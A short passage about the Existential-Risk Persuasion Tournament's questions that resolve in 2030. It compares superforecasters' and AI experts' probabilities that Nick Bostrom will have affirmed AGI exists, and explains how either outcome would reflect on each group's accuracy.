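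The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, allowing the first comparison of accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over about eight. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, although only five experts answered. If he has, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters' probability will have been only slightly higher, at 99% against 91%.
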